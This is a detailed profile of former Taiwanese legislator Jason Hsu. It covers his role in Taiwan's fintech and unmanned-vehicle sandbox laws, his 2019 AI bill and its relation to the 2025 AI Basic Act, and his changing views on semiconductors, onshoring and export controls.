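# Jason Hsu on AI Governance and Technology Regulation

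## Career and the regulatory sandbox laws, 2016 to 2020

Jason Hsu (許毓仁) is a former Taiwanese legislator who now works on technology and security policy in Washington. He comes from Kaohsiung, took a degree at National Chengchi University in Taipei, and co-founded TEDxTaipei, a local series of TED-style talks. From February 2016 to January 2020 he sat in the Legislative Yuan, Taiwan's parliament, as a legislator-at-large, a seat filled from a party's national list rather than by a district. His party, the Kuomintang (KMT, or Chinese Nationalist Party), held the presidency until May 2016 and was in opposition for the rest of his term. In May 2019 he led the first bill on artificial intelligence to reach the parliament.

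He then moved into research and think-tank work. The Oslo Freedom Forum, a human rights conference, lists him as a former chief initiative officer of Taiwan AI Labs, a research laboratory in Taipei. At Yale Law School he led a team that designed a war game about a blockade of Taiwan. He also earned a master's in public administration at the Harvard Kennedy School, according to *Jason Hsu, Senior Fellow, Hudson Institute*, a profile from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress. By 2024 he was a visiting fellow at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, and a policy adviser to the AI company Liquid AI, according to the Milken Institute's *Jason Hsu*. Hudson Institute's *Jason Hsu* lists him as a senior fellow by November 2025.

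Hsu's biographies credit him with many laws. *Jason Hsu*, a profile from WestExec, a consultancy that lists him as a senior adviser, describes him as the initiator and sponsor of a financial technology sandbox act, an autonomous vehicles act, security token guidelines and several other measures. Subjects usually supply such profiles themselves. The Milken Institute, for example, warns readers that speakers write their own and that it does not check them. The parliamentary record supports a narrower claim, but reading it requires a rough knowledge of how a bill moves through the legislature.

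### A list member in opposition

In Taiwan, a bill can come from the cabinet (the Executive Yuan), a party caucus, or a member with at least fifteen co-signers. The chamber sends it to a committee, which normally considers rival bills on the same subject together and works out one text. Party caucuses negotiate what the committee leaves unresolved. The chamber then votes on the articles at second reading and settles the wording at third, and the president promulgates the law.

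During Hsu's term the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) held 68 of the 113 seats, and from May 2016 the presidency as well, so no KMT bill could pass without DPP votes. Opposition parties can pass bills when they have enough seats, as they did in August 2026, when the balance of seats was different and they carried a drone procurement bill by 60 votes to 50, as Focus Taiwan reported in *Legislature passes drone procurement bill with US$7.56bn spending cap* (2026). Hsu could propose a rival text in committee and hope that some of it would be adopted.

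### The financial technology law

A regulatory sandbox lets a firm test a product for a limited time and on a limited scale, with some rules suspended and a regulator watching. Taiwan modelled its sandbox on the one run by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. A start-up whose app holds customers' money has to run the app to show that it is safe, but outside a sandbox this may amount to taking deposits without a banking licence, which is a crime.

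British and Singaporean financial regulators could waive many of their own rules under existing powers, but Taiwan's could not, so Taiwan wrote an act. Liu Ying-chen, in *淺析金融科技監理沙盒制度下之消費者保護機制* (劉, 2017), an analysis of consumer protection in the draft law, attributes the Taiwanese regulator's lack of such powers to the principle that certain matters need a statute. Audrey Tang, then the minister for digital affairs, described the idea to visitors as "for a limited time, a limited place, let's co-create a regulation", with the government working alongside firms.

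The cabinet approved a draft of the act on 4 May 2017, the Legislative Yuan passed it on 29 December, and it took effect on 30 April 2018, according to the chronology in the Global Entrepreneurship Network's *Act on Financial Technology Innovations and Experiments*. The committee had six proposals, which the Legislative Yuan's gazette (立法院公報) prints side by side. Hsu led one of them, which had 29 signatories in all. The time limits in the bills roughly show how they differed.

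| Text | First period | Extension |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinet | 6 months | once, up to 6 months |
| Tseng Ming-tsung and others | 1 year | if the regulator agrees |
| New Power Party caucus | 3 months to 1 year | once, up to 6 months |
| Karen Yu and others | 6 months | twice, up to 6 months each |
| Chen Lai Su-mei and others | 6 months | once, up to 3 months |
| Hsu and others | 1 year | twice, up to 6 months each |
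| Committee | 1 year | up to 6 months each time, 3 years in all |
| Law as passed | 1 year | once, up to 6 months; more, up to 3 years in all, only if a financial law needs amending |

Much of Hsu's bill repeats the cabinet's draft word for word, but he changed several provisions. He argued in his explanatory notes that a very short test is rushed, that a very long one is no longer an experiment, and that a full year gives a firm time to learn from its customers. He wanted firms to be able to adjust a product during the test in response to customers, and regulators to review their rules every quarter instead of waiting for the end. He also proposed legal immunity for the officials who ran the tests, because he thought civil servants would not approve anything unusual if they might have to answer for it later. Under his bill, a minister would settle disputes between ministries.

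The committee's text kept Hsu's one-year first period, which Tseng, a KMT colleague, had also proposed. It also gave applicants a seat at the review meetings, as both Hsu and the DPP's Karen Yu had asked. It left out his immunity for officials, and the committee rejected outright his clauses on tax incentives, loan guarantees, a financial technology cluster and help with listing shares. On this record, Hsu initiated one of the sandbox bills and can fairly be called a contributor to the act. The Taipei Times (2017), reporting the final vote, named Yu as the legislator who initiated the bill and quoted Hsu as a supporter. He called the law "better late than never" and said its three-year maximum was the longest in the world.

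Under the bill that the legislative committee sent to the floor, an individual, a partnership or a company could apply to the Financial Supervisory Commission (FSC), Taiwan's financial regulator, if the business needed a financial licence. The applicant had to describe what was new about the business, how many people and how much money it would involve, the risks, and how customers could withdraw. The FSC had 60 days to decide after a review meeting with outside experts. Hsu had wanted people from industry to attend that meeting and to hold at least half the seats on the panel that judged a finished test. The legislative committee decided that experts and scholars would make up at least half of both panels. According to the Taipei Times, the final act required outside experts to make up between a third and a half of the review committee.

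Once it approved a test, the FSC could suspend its own regulations and administrative rules, and those of other agencies if they consented. The penalties for unlicensed banking, payments, insurance, securities and similar business did not apply within the approved scope, but a firm that went outside that scope lost the protection. The rules on money laundering and terrorist financing stayed in force. The committee's text did not cap the number of customers or the amount of money involved, and left limits on scale to FSC regulations.

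Customers were well protected on paper. A firm could not contract out of its liability to them. It had to explain the test and get their consent beforehand, and it had to give them a way to withdraw. Ambiguous contract terms were interpreted in the customer's favor. Customers could take disputes to the Financial Ombudsman Institution, as they could with an ordinary bank.

The weak point was the stage after the test. The firm would report within a month, and the FSC would assess the results within 60 days. If the test had gone well, the FSC was to review its rules, and if a statute needed changing, it had to send a draft amendment to the cabinet within three months. But the cabinet stated explicitly in its notes that a good assessment was neither a licence nor grounds for one, so the firm still had to apply under the ordinary financial laws. In *我國金融科技創新實驗落地機制之檢視與構建* (彭 and 臧), an article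 on this stage written while the bill was pending, Peng Jin-lung and Tsang Cheng-yun judged the draft's provisions for it incomplete. They proposed separate routes out of the sandbox for financial and non-financial firms, with licences fitted to the business.

Under Hsu's bill, a firm that completed its test successfully could keep operating, with the same immunity, while the government revised the law. The committee's text has no such clause. In hindsight, the clause looks like the most useful thing he proposed, although a slow legislature could have turned a temporary exemption into a semi-permanent one.

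### The unmanned vehicle law

Taiwan applied the same method to driverless cars, ships and drones a year later. There is little evidence that Hsu wrote this law. A 2024 Ministry of Digital Affairs policy paper on radio frequencies for these experiments (數位發展部) describes the act as an Executive Yuan proposal. Li and Hwang, in the technology newspaper DIGITIMES, name a cabinet official, Andrew Yeh, as its architect. WestExec credits Hsu with an "Autonomous Vehicles Management Act", which is not this law's title. Unless a bill of his own turns up, he is best described as having promoted the law.

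The Legislative Yuan passed the act on 30 November 2018, and it took effect on 1 June 2019. The text published by the Ministry of Economic Affairs, *無人載具科技創新實驗條例* (經濟部, 2018), goes further in some ways than the financial act. The ministry can suspend statutes as well as regulations, and Chambers' *Technology and Outsourcing 2025* (2025) lists provisions of the Road Traffic Management and Penalty Act, the Highway Act and the Civil Aviation Act among them. The ministry can add other laws if a test requires it, but civil and criminal liability and the money-laundering rules stay in force. A test runs for one year, and the ministry can extend it once by up to another year. If the responsible authority finds that a law needs amending, the test can be extended further, up to four years in total. The act again sets no fixed cap on scale, and the ministry decides the scale of each plan.

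The Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI), a government-backed laboratory, ran a shuttle at Taoyuan International Airport with the airport company. Wang Tzu-hsiung's *國際無人載具法制趨勢及我國沙盒法規驗證* (王, 2023) lists it as a staff shuttle.

An applicant such as ITRI must first show results from simulation or a closed site, because the act does not allow a first test on an open road. It then files a plan covering insurance, traffic effects, a data recorder and a continuous link that lets a human supervisor take control, along with the consent of the site's manager, in this case the airport company. A panel of officials, lawyers and technical experts reviews the plan. People from industry hold between a quarter and a third of the seats. The panel must find that existing law offers no way to permit the test. The ministry decides within 60 days and names the rules it is suspending, and the transport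 authority then issues plates.

During the test, the operator posts notices at the site and reports every month how often and why a human took over. After an accident, the operator must stop the test at once and may resume only when the ministry and the transport authority agree that it is safe. Passengers have contract protections like those of bank customers in the financial sandbox. The plan must also cover bystanders, who are more likely to be injured by a vehicle test than by a payments app.

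The programme office that runs the scheme describes in *沙盒實驗推動成果* (無人載具科技創新實驗計畫辦公室, 2023) how top speeds were set from feasibility tests at each site. The top speed at Taoyuan was 50 kilometres an hour, the fastest for a driverless shuttle test in Taiwan, and the office counts the project as the world's second airport shuttle sandbox. The operator must send the ministry a report on results, accidents and human interventions within 30 days of the end of a test. The ministry can then choose to hold an evaluation meeting. Unlike the FSC, it has no duty to draft an amendment, and the act gives a successful operator no path to a permanent service. This fits the view of the lawyers Hsiung, Shen and Guo in *Taiwan navigates path on autonomous vehicle law* that the act's purpose is to develop industry, not to regulate traffic.

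### Cryptocurrency

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, nicknamed Hsu the "Crypto Congressman". Hsu set up a cross-party parliamentary group on blockchain and cryptocurrency and talked about making Taiwan a "crypto island", with a special zone for foreign firms. He also pressed for rules on security token offerings, in which a company raises money by selling digital tokens that work like shares or bonds.

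The FSC issued such rules in late 2019. Hsu criticised them in Forkast's *‘Crypto Congressman’ ex Rep. Jason Hsu*, an interview from February 2020, just after he left office. He called the restrictions too high for companies to operate under and doubted that a licence was viable. He said Taiwan was "losing momentum" while Singapore issued guidelines and digital banking licences. He blamed a "finance first" mentality that protects established institutions, and wanted regulators to let technology firms change finance "while protecting investors". WestExec nonetheless counts the security token guidelines among the measures he initiated and sponsored. The two accounts are compatible if he campaigned for rules and the regulator, which wrote them, made them stricter than he wanted.

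Hsu made his complaint before the crypto exchange FTX went bankrupt in 2022. Chambers' *Fintech 2026* (2026) reports that after that collapse and a number of fraud cases in Taiwan, the FSC issued guidelines for crypto businesses in September 2023 under the money-laundering law. The caution that Hsu attributed to incumbents had at least one other justification, the risk of collapse and fraud.

### How much use the sandboxes got

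Critics were right that few firms used the financial sandbox. According to an undated chapter on Taiwan in Legal 500, a guide to law firms, there had been nine approvals since April 2018, four of them successfully implemented, and none in the most recent two years. The Global Entrepreneurship Network reports that critics find the act too restrictive, and cites research by the World Bank and a partner body that a sandbox can cost more than $1 million to run. No figure for Taiwan's costs is available, but that would be a lot to spend on nine approvals.

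The low number of approvals doesn't by itself show whether the FSC turned firms away or firms stopped applying. The licence requirements after a test are plausibly part of the explanation. A start-up has little reason to enter the sandbox if it will face the same requirements after a year or more of testing, unless it expects the law to change in time. Scholars were still proposing repairs seven years after the act took effect. *Regulatory Policy from Passive Defense to Active Assistance* (Wu, 2025), a doctoral thesis at National Taiwan University, aims to rebuild the act.

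The act's defence is that a sandbox with few users can still be useful if it leads to changes in the rules. Parliament planned for this with a companion amendment to the electronic payments law (總統府, 2018), which opened payment tests to firms outside the industry. The amendment required the regulator to review the law in light of those tests, but not to change it.

The vehicle sandbox did better. By November 2023 the programme office had approved 18 experiments, 15 with cars, two with ships and one with a drone. The cars had covered about 48,000 kilometres on real roads and carried about 51,000 passengers. Eleven months later the total number of approved experiments was a little over 19. Most of them probably could not have happened lawfully without the act.

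It is less clear whether the projects advanced the technology. *Unmanned Vehicle Technology Innovation Sandbox*, a thesis based on interviews with 12 people who planned, managed, ran or assisted the projects, reports that most operators were small or medium-sized firms under financial strain. It also reports that local governments, anxious not to fall behind one another, favoured technically undemanding projects that did not give the industry the progress it needed. The sample is small, and the interviewees had interests at stake. But in 2023, four years after applications opened, the programme office's slides still treated the move from sandbox to regular commercial service as something to study.

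## The 2019 AI bill and the law Taiwan passed in 2025

In May 2019, 21 legislators led by Hsu proposed a Basic Act on AI Development (人工智慧發展基本法). In Taiwan, a basic act sets principles and duties for government and leaves the detailed rules to later laws. On 23 December 2025, the Legislative Yuan passed an AI Basic Act (人工智慧基本法) of 20 articles, which took effect on 14 January 2026.

The fullest account of how the Act came about is in Chang Chung-hsin's *人工智慧基本法與智慧財產權之保護* (2026), an article on the Act and intellectual property. Chang teaches law at Soochow University and used to work at Taiwan's intellectual property office. He says the bill from Hsu's group was the first legislative proposal on AI in Taiwan.

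### The missing text of the 2019 bill

Chang gives the bill's document number but none of its articles, and online searches have not found the text, so the bill can't be compared with the Act point by point. The available record doesn't show how the bill defined AI, which ministry it put in charge, or whether it dealt with ethics, data, liability, experiments or support for industry.

Hsu's bill was titled a basic act, so it probably set out principles for government rather than a code for companies. PPC Land, a trade publication, describes all the AI bills that parliament has discussed since 2019 this way. Hsu's title also includes the word "development" (發展), which the Act's title lacks. That may mean his bill leaned towards promoting the industry, or it may mean little. Hsu's other bills and the KMT's later drafts are poor substitutes for the bill's text, because there is no evidence that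 he reused his earlier bills in it or that his party reused it in the later drafts.

The bill did not become law. JD Supra, a legal news site, reported before the Act passed that legislators had been proposing AI laws since 2019 and that Taiwan still had none. Taiwan's legislature drops all undecided bills at the end of each term, except budgets and petitions. Hsu's term ended in January 2020. Unless the sponsors withdrew the bill or the legislature rejected it before then, it lapsed after about eight months.

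At a committee meeting on 4 August 2025, KMT legislator Ko Chih-en gave a different account, saying that President Tsai Ing-wen's administration had unveiled a draft of the AI law in 2019 (Taipei Times, 2025). The record does not support this. Strong (2019) reported in *Taiwan science ministry and universities launch AI development guidelines* that the ministry and four universities launched a set of guidelines in September 2019. These were ethical guidance for people working on AI, and parliament did not vote on them. Chang dates the executive branch's work on a bill to 2024, and Ko complained at the same meeting that the cabinet had failed to present one.

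She, or the newspaper paraphrasing her, probably conflated the guidelines with Hsu's bill, which came out four months apart. If the mistake was hers, she credited the government with a bill that a member of her own party had led.

### Six years of drafts

The next bill in Chang's account was the AI Development Act (人工智慧發展法), which came from the Taiwan People's Party (TPP), a smaller opposition party, in September 2022. It was the first from a party caucus. Parliament was still hardly treating AI as a separate subject. A committee hearing that December covered AI, virtual currency, digital assets, digital human rights, financial technology and the metaverse, all as part of a discussion on teaching schools about fraud and money laundering.

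In March 2023 a private body, the International Artificial Intelligence and Law Research Foundation, put forward a separate draft whose English name, "Basic Law for Developments of Artificial Intelligence", is almost the same as that of Hsu's bill. A year later, the week after the European Parliament passed the EU's AI Act, KMT legislators presented a draft basic act at a joint news conference with the foundation. Wu Tsung-hsien, one of the legislators, said Taiwan needed a legal basis for an AI system with distinctly Taiwanese characteristics, the Taipei Times (2024) reported. He also hoped the law would calm fears that AI would replace people at work.

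By then the executive branch was preparing its own bill. The National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), which succeeded the science ministry, published an 18-article draft on 15 July 2024. The law firm TIPLO's summary, *Taiwan NSTC rolls out draft proposal for Artificial intelligence Basic Act* (2024), lists rewards and tax breaks for AI research, risk classes, labels on AI output, and provisions on accountability, compensation and insurance.

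The council sent the draft to the cabinet in October. In February 2025 the cabinet handed the bill to the Ministry of Digital Affairs, because the ministry already handled data governance and AI risk management. KMT legislators had meanwhile filed their own bills. According to the Taipei Times, academics and people from industry at a joint committee hearing in April talked less about the competing bills than about wanting the government to lead the development of a language model based on Taiwanese content, and wanting copyright law that would make this easier.

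The cabinet finally sent its bill to parliament on 28 August 2025, about three weeks after Ko's complaint. K&L Gates' *New Development* (2025) calls it a slightly revised version of the council's 2024 draft and notes that the cabinet did not plan a new agency to regulate AI. The KMT and the TPP outnumbered the DPP in parliament, so the cabinet could not insist on its own text. The law parliament passed in December included several provisions the cabinet had not proposed.

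### What the Act requires

Most articles in the promulgated text begin with "the government shall". Article 3 defines AI as a system that can operate autonomously and that uses machine learning and algorithms to turn input into predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The NSTC is the central authority, but each ministry deals with AI in its own field.

Article 4 lists seven principles that the government must follow when it promotes AI, which Baker McKenzie (2026) describes as internationally prevalent. The first is sustainability, which covers social fairness as well as the environment. The second is human autonomy, which includes allowing people to supervise AI systems. The third is the protection of privacy and trade secrets, and the fourth is security against attacks. The fifth is transparency, under which AI output should carry suitable disclosure or labels so that people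 can judge the risks. The sixth is fairness, under which developers should avoid biased algorithms as far as possible. The seventh is accountability, both within an organisation and towards society.

The principles can conflict, and the Act does not rank them. Under the privacy principle alone, the government should both minimize the use of personal data and promote the opening and reuse of data that isn't sensitive.

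One KMT bill, from Wan Mei-ling and others, would have added intellectual property protection to the list. A later amendment included the idea, but the final law left it out. Chang takes the omission as a sign that legislators worried copyright could hold AI back. The Act mentions intellectual property only in Article 13, on data.

Under Article 6, the premier convenes a national AI strategy committee of experts, civil society and industry representatives, ministers, agency heads, and city and county leaders. The committee coordinates and supervises national AI policy and draws up an outline for AI development. It must meet at least once a year and whenever something urgent happens. The cabinet argued in May 2025 that it could handle emergencies through existing arrangements between ministries. It already had a coordinating group on digital law, chaired by three ministers without portfolio,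 with a subgroup for AI. Chang expects the new committee to take over part of that group's work. Including outsiders and local governments is a real change, but a committee that may meet only once a year will depend heavily on the NSTC staff who prepare its business.

Article 11 is the most contentious part. When rules on AI conflict with other rules, it gives priority to the interpretation that promotes new technology and services, if the result is consistent with the seven principles. It also directs the government to provide "fair use" (合理使用) for AI development and training. In copyright law, fair use means using someone's work lawfully without permission.

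Chang thinks much of this cannot work as written. Parliament defines fair use in the Copyright Act and courts apply it case by case, so a ministry cannot grant it. Taiwanese law also has a rule that a specific statute prevails over a general one, and he regards the Copyright Act as the specific statute here. He uses student theses as a test case. The law on academic degrees requires the National Library to let readers see theses on its premises, even if the student objects. He thinks the library should not use Article 11 to feed those theses into a language model, because this would not be consistent with the seven principles.

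His argument is persuasive where a statute is clear, but Article 11 may still matter where an official has to choose between two plausible readings of a rule. Officials do this often, and few of those choices reach a court.

Article 16 requires the Ministry of Digital Affairs to promote a framework for classifying AI risks that fits international standards. Other ministries must use it to write rules for their own fields as the risks require. They decide which uses are high-risk in consultation with the digital ministry, whereas the EU's AI Act sets out risk levels and banned uses in the law itself. Article 5 requires clear warnings on high-risk products. According to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), the digital ministry planned as of May to start with checklists that agencies would use to find and assess risks. It was in talks with the financial regulator and the labour,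 health and education ministries about going first.

Article 17 requires the government to settle who is liable when a high-risk use of AI causes harm, and to set up remedies, compensation or insurance. Research is exempt until someone tests the system in a real environment or offers it as a service. At present, an injured person must rely on older law. In Chambers' example, someone hit by a self-driving car might have to convince a judge that the car's user counts as its "driver".

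Article 18 gives the government two years, until January 2028, to review its existing rules. The responsible body must amend or repeal rules that conflict with the Act and write any that are missing. Until then, if existing rules do not cover a question, the ministry concerned consults the NSTC and interprets the law in line with the Act. The Act sets no consequence for a ministry that misses the deadline.

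### A law without penalties

Chang classes the Act as soft law, meaning that it states principles and policy without penalties for breaking them. He groups Taiwan with the United States, Britain, Japan and Singapore, and contrasts it with the EU and South Korea, which have passed AI laws with penalties. Chambers reports that there has been no enforcement because the Act places no obligations on the private sector.

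Suppose a company sells hiring software that discriminates against older applicants. Article 5 requires the government to prevent uses of AI that break the law through discrimination, and Article 16 requires it to restrict or ban them "in accordance with laws and regulations". The regulator would therefore have to find another statute, probably in employment law, that prohibits what the company did and sets a penalty. If no such statute applied, the regulator could not fine the company under the AI Basic Act.

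The Act places some legal duties on the government, so "soft" is a slightly misleading word for those parts. The premier has to set up the committee, and Article 19 requires agencies to assess the risks when they use AI in their own work. However, the Act gives citizens no specific way to enforce these duties.

Rights groups had objected earlier, to the council's 2024 draft. In *The Fundamental Law of Artificial Intelligence is a castle in the air*, the Taiwan Association for Human Rights complained that the draft had no concrete path for governing the development and use of AI. It also objected to the draft's Article 5, which said the interpretation of other laws should "not hinder the development of new technologies". The Judicial Reform Foundation, which campaigns on the courts and the rule of law, began its response to the draft from the position that people are protected only when the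 law recognises their rights and a workable, accountable system backs those rights.

The final Act partly addresses the first complaint by naming a central authority and setting a deadline for the missing rules. The campaigners lost ground on the conflict between technology and other laws, because giving priority to new technology goes further than not hindering it. The condition about the seven principles offers some protection, but the principles are broad and officials will usually be the first to interpret them. The Judicial Reform Foundation's standard is even harder for the Act to meet. Chang, who is not a campaigner, comes close to the foundation's view when he writes that the Act's greatest defect is its failure to set out people's basic rights in relation to AI, rather than its lack of penalties.

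Still, there is a reasonable case for a law of principles. AI raises different problems in a hospital than in a bank, and Taiwan already has regulators who know each field. The financial regulator issued AI guidelines for financial firms in June 2024, well before the Act. A detailed statute covering every field would have been hard to write and might have become outdated quickly. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Artificial Intelligence Basic Act*, an official summary, presents the law mainly as a way to speed up innovation safely. There was also fear of the EU's approach, which Chang notes the United States attacked as an obstacle to innovation at the Paris AI summit in February 2025.

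But this case depends on ministries and parliament doing the rest of the work. A ministry can issue regulations only within existing statutes, and anything more needs the Legislative Yuan's approval. Taiwan's sandbox laws had the same problem, since regulators could learn from a test without the law changing afterwards. The AI Basic Act at least sets a deadline for the rules. The lead ministry was still planning checklists in May 2026, so it is too early to judge whether the approach has succeeded.

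### How much of the Act goes back to Hsu

Hsu's group came first, but this doesn't show that anyone used its bill. A better test is where the Act's provisions came from, and Chang's article and its notes give an origin for several of them.

| Provision | Origin according to Chang | The executive branch's text |
|---|---|---|
| NSTC as central authority (Article 2) | Six bills by legislators | Cabinet bill named no authority |
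| National strategy committee (Article 6) | Bills led by Ko Ju-chun and Hsu Yu-chen | Cabinet had reservations |
| Incentives for industry (Article 10) | A later TPP bill | Council's 2024 draft already had rewards and tax breaks |
| Priority for new technology (Article 11) | Bills led by Ko Ju-chun and Hsu Yu-chen | Not in the cabinet bill in this form |

All of these bills date from the parliament elected in 2024. Hsu Yu-chen (許宇甄), a KMT legislator, is not Jason Hsu, though both could appear as "Legislator Hsu" in English. Chang mentions Jason Hsu's bill only as the first of the series and traces no article of the Act to it.

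Resemblance alone would be weak evidence that Hsu's bill influenced the Act, as the incentives show. Chang credits them to the TPP, but the council had proposed rewards and tax breaks before that TPP bill reached parliament. Most of the Act's seven principles match the science ministry's 2019 guidelines, which had eight, including human autonomy, safety, fairness, privacy, explainability and accountability. Wang Chi-hsuan, a legal scholar who compared the council's draft with the private foundation's, found that the ethical principles in both differed little from those of the world's major countries and regions. So even if Hsu's bill were found and contained the same principles as the Act, both sets could have come from the same international documents.

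He may have had an indirect influence by putting the subject on parliament's agenda or his party's, though the timing gives this idea little support. More than three years passed before the TPP's bill, and about five before the executive branch began its own. KMT legislators returned to the subject in 2024 alongside a foundation that had published a draft the year before, and Wu pointed to the EU's new law. Evidence could still emerge, for example if the explanatory notes to one of the later bills cite the 2019 text. The record so far supports calling Hsu the leader of Taiwan's first AI bill, but not an author of its AI law.

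The Act's closest link to his earlier work is the second paragraph of Article 11, which allows but does not require ministries to set up "innovative experimental environments" for AI products and services. This extends the sandbox idea to any field. By 2025, however, Taiwan already had two sandbox laws that the Act's drafters could copy.

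## Chips and Taiwan's security

Much of Hsu's writing since he left parliament is about semiconductors, and it often returns to the silicon shield, the idea that the world's need for Taiwanese chips protects the island. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank, describes two ways the shield is supposed to work. China has a reason not to invade because it needs the chips and would probably lose them in a war, and the United States has a reason to help Taiwan because it needs them too.

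A policy can weaken one effect without weakening the other. An export ban that stops China from buying advanced chips reduces Beijing's reason for restraint but doesn't change American dependence on Taiwanese chips. A chip plant in Arizona reduces that dependence but leaves Beijing's reason for restraint mostly unchanged. Hsu has worried about both problems, sometimes at different times.

Most of this dependence is on Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips that firms such as Apple and Nvidia design. In December 2022 Hsu wrote in the Taipei Times that Taiwan produced 65 percent of the world's semiconductors and more than 90 percent of the most advanced ones. Hsu and Reynolds (2024), in *Building a Silicon Consensus between the United States and Its Allies*, write that TSMC alone makes 90 percent of advanced chips, but their figure comes from a 2023 magazine article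 and is a rough guide to the position in 2026. Taiwan also builds the servers that hold AI chips. Hudson Institute's *US-Taiwan AI Cooperation and Challenges* (2025) describes the most advanced servers as a product of American software and Taiwanese manufacturing.

In a December 2022 commentary for Project Syndicate, Hsu argued that China could not take Taiwan's chip plants by force. TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, had said that a war would destroy them or leave them inoperable. Hsu also wrote that Xi Jinping was serious about unification, by force if necessary. A leader who wants Taiwan for its own sake might accept the loss of the chips, so the plants give Beijing a reason for restraint but can't guarantee it.

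Hsu called TSMC's decision to build more in the United States "understandable". But he thought that production abroad would at some point deprive Taiwan of its shield, and he advised the company to pace itself and keep its most advanced chips in Taiwan.

### The 2023 argument against onshoring

In April 2023, Hsu and the University of Chicago economist Chang-Tai Hsieh took a harder line in *How America Should Support Taiwan*. They criticized onshoring, the American effort to move chip production into the United States, which Congress had backed with the $280 billion CHIPS and Science Act.

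Their argument, which the Taipei Times printed in full, starts from the premise that Taiwan's security depends on prosperity and self-government. Taiwan won't give up self-government, so it can't make itself safe by accommodating Beijing, at least under China's current leaders. Its prosperity depends heavily on chips. Under American pressure, TSMC was planning to spend $40 billion in Arizona, where production costs more. It would have to raise its prices or accept lower profits, and might then be unable to afford the research that keeps it ahead. If TSMC lost its lead, Taiwan would lose both income and its silicon shield.

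Hsieh and Hsu also thought that American rhetoric could do the same harm more quickly. Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, had called American dependence on Taiwan for advanced chips "downright scary and untenable". They thought such talk frightened investors and implied that Washington did not consider Taiwan a reliable partner.

They asked Washington for a bilateral free-trade agreement and support for Taiwan's entry into two regional economic groupings. They wanted the United States to keep to its "one China" position and avoid provocative gestures, such as Nancy Pelosi's 2022 visit to Taipei, and they warned that a shift to "containing" China would bring the crisis closer. They also wanted Taiwan to keep investing in asymmetric defence (cheaper weapons and tactics that make an invasion costly), cyber defence and military training.

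They offer little evidence for the economic part of their argument. They cite higher costs in Arizona without giving a figure, and they quote TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, who said he did not understand why Washington wanted to move production away from efficient Asian sites. They do not estimate how much research TSMC would have to cut. Their appeal to Washington also has a gap. Raimondo had complained that the United States depended too much on one threatened island, and they replied that a prosperous and innovative TSMC would make the supply chain more resilient. That may be true in peacetime, but it does little to address American concerns about a blockade.

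They also depend on chips being a large part of why Washington supports Taiwan. Templeman (2026), in *Thinking through America's baseline priorities on Taiwan*, lists four reasons American governments have given for this support since 1950, including geography, symbolism and economic interests. If he is right, the United States would still have reasons to help Taiwan even if Taiwan made a smaller share of America's chips.

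### How Hsu's position changed

By September 2023 Hsu was already making a different argument. At a panel recorded in Brookings' *Strengthening US Semiconductor Supply Chain Resilience* (2023), he said that TSMC's Arizona project had to succeed, because delays there made the American chip effort look weak, and he hoped for a second or third CHIPS Act. He now criticized how Washington was onshoring chipmaking, saying it paid for factories but neglected the suppliers, engineers and packaging plants around them. Chips made in Arizona would have to go back to Taiwan for packaging, the stage that turns finished silicon into a usable component, and Hsu said this "defeats the purpose". He put the extra cost of an American-made chip at 150 to 200 percent, without giving a source.

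This is a change from April, when he and Hsieh presented the same plant as a threat to Taiwan. In 2024 he and Sam Reynolds, a technology researcher in Taipei, called TSMC's success in America a strategic priority for Washington. Hsieh kept to the earlier argument. TrendForce's *TSMC's Former VP Burn Lin and Others Discuss* (2024) reports that he published an article called "How America's CHIPS Act Hurts Taiwan" with two veterans of Taiwan's chip industry, and without Hsu. The strongest argument against onshoring may therefore have been more Hsieh's than Hsu's, though Hsu put his name to it. The two evidently stayed on good terms, since Hudson Institute lists Hsu as moderator and Hsieh as a speaker for a July 2025 panel on tariffs.

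At Hudson, Hsu moved further towards helping the United States build its own industry. In March 2025 he launched a semiconductor programme with a panel of company representatives, recorded in Hudson Institute's *Building a Sustainable and Successful Semiconductor Ecosystem under the Trump Administration* (2025). He said that building a chip plant was "not like opening a bubble tea shop" and that Taiwan had needed 30 years. He asked the panel what the United States lacked to replicate Taiwan's model quickly, or at least to make something work.

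In a later Hudson Institute policy memo, *Five Ways to Bolster the US Semiconductor Ecosystem Under the Trump Administration*, Hsu backs reshoring and does not mention the silicon shield. He asks Congress to renew and widen the tax credit for chip investment, and wants lighter environmental permitting and more engineers.

The memo has a lot in common with what the companies said on the panel. TSMC's representative had complained that the company couldn't start its third Arizona plant without an air permit, and the memo uses the same example. It also includes an industry figure that Tokyo Electron's representative quoted, of $16.50 in economic growth for each public dollar spent on chip research. The memo's closing test for any policy, whether the policy makes innovation in the United States more or less likely, closely follows a line from MediaTek's lobbyist. These firms stood to gain from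 the tax credits and faster permits, though that doesn't make the recommendations wrong.

Hsu doesn't explain the change in any of these later pieces. One possible reason is that the Arizona plants were going ahead anyway, and a half-failed project would have cost Taiwan money without earning it much goodwill. Another is that he was now writing for American policymakers, who have little interest in an argument that their country should stay dependent. In a December 2025 article in the Taipei Times, he still wanted Taiwan to make itself indispensable to American interests.

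### Export controls and "good enough" chips

Hsu has been more consistent on sales to China. In October 2022, the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking machines. That December, Hsu warned that cutting China off completely could "leave China with nothing to lose by invading".

His fullest statement is the 2024 article with Reynolds. They proposed that the United States allow "monitored yet unrestricted" sales of its best AI chips to China and keep control of the machines that make such chips. China would continue buying chips made by TSMC, so it would still have something to lose, and Washington could stop the supply if Beijing crossed a red line. They thought a complete ban would push China to develop its own chips.

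They had some evidence for this. Nvidia's chief executive said the restrictions had given his company two dozen new competitors in China. Chinese factories were reportedly taking apart gaming graphics cards and reusing the processors in AI servers. A year after Washington restricted Intel processors for Chinese supercomputers in 2015, China unveiled the world's fastest supercomputer, built without American chips. The supercomputer is weaker evidence than it looks, because a government can build one machine at almost any price, while replacing Nvidia requires making huge numbers of chips at a tolerable cost.

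The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues in *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* that China set out to end its dependence on foreign chipmaking equipment long before the United States expanded its controls. This weakens the claim that the controls created the ambition, although they could still have made it more urgent.

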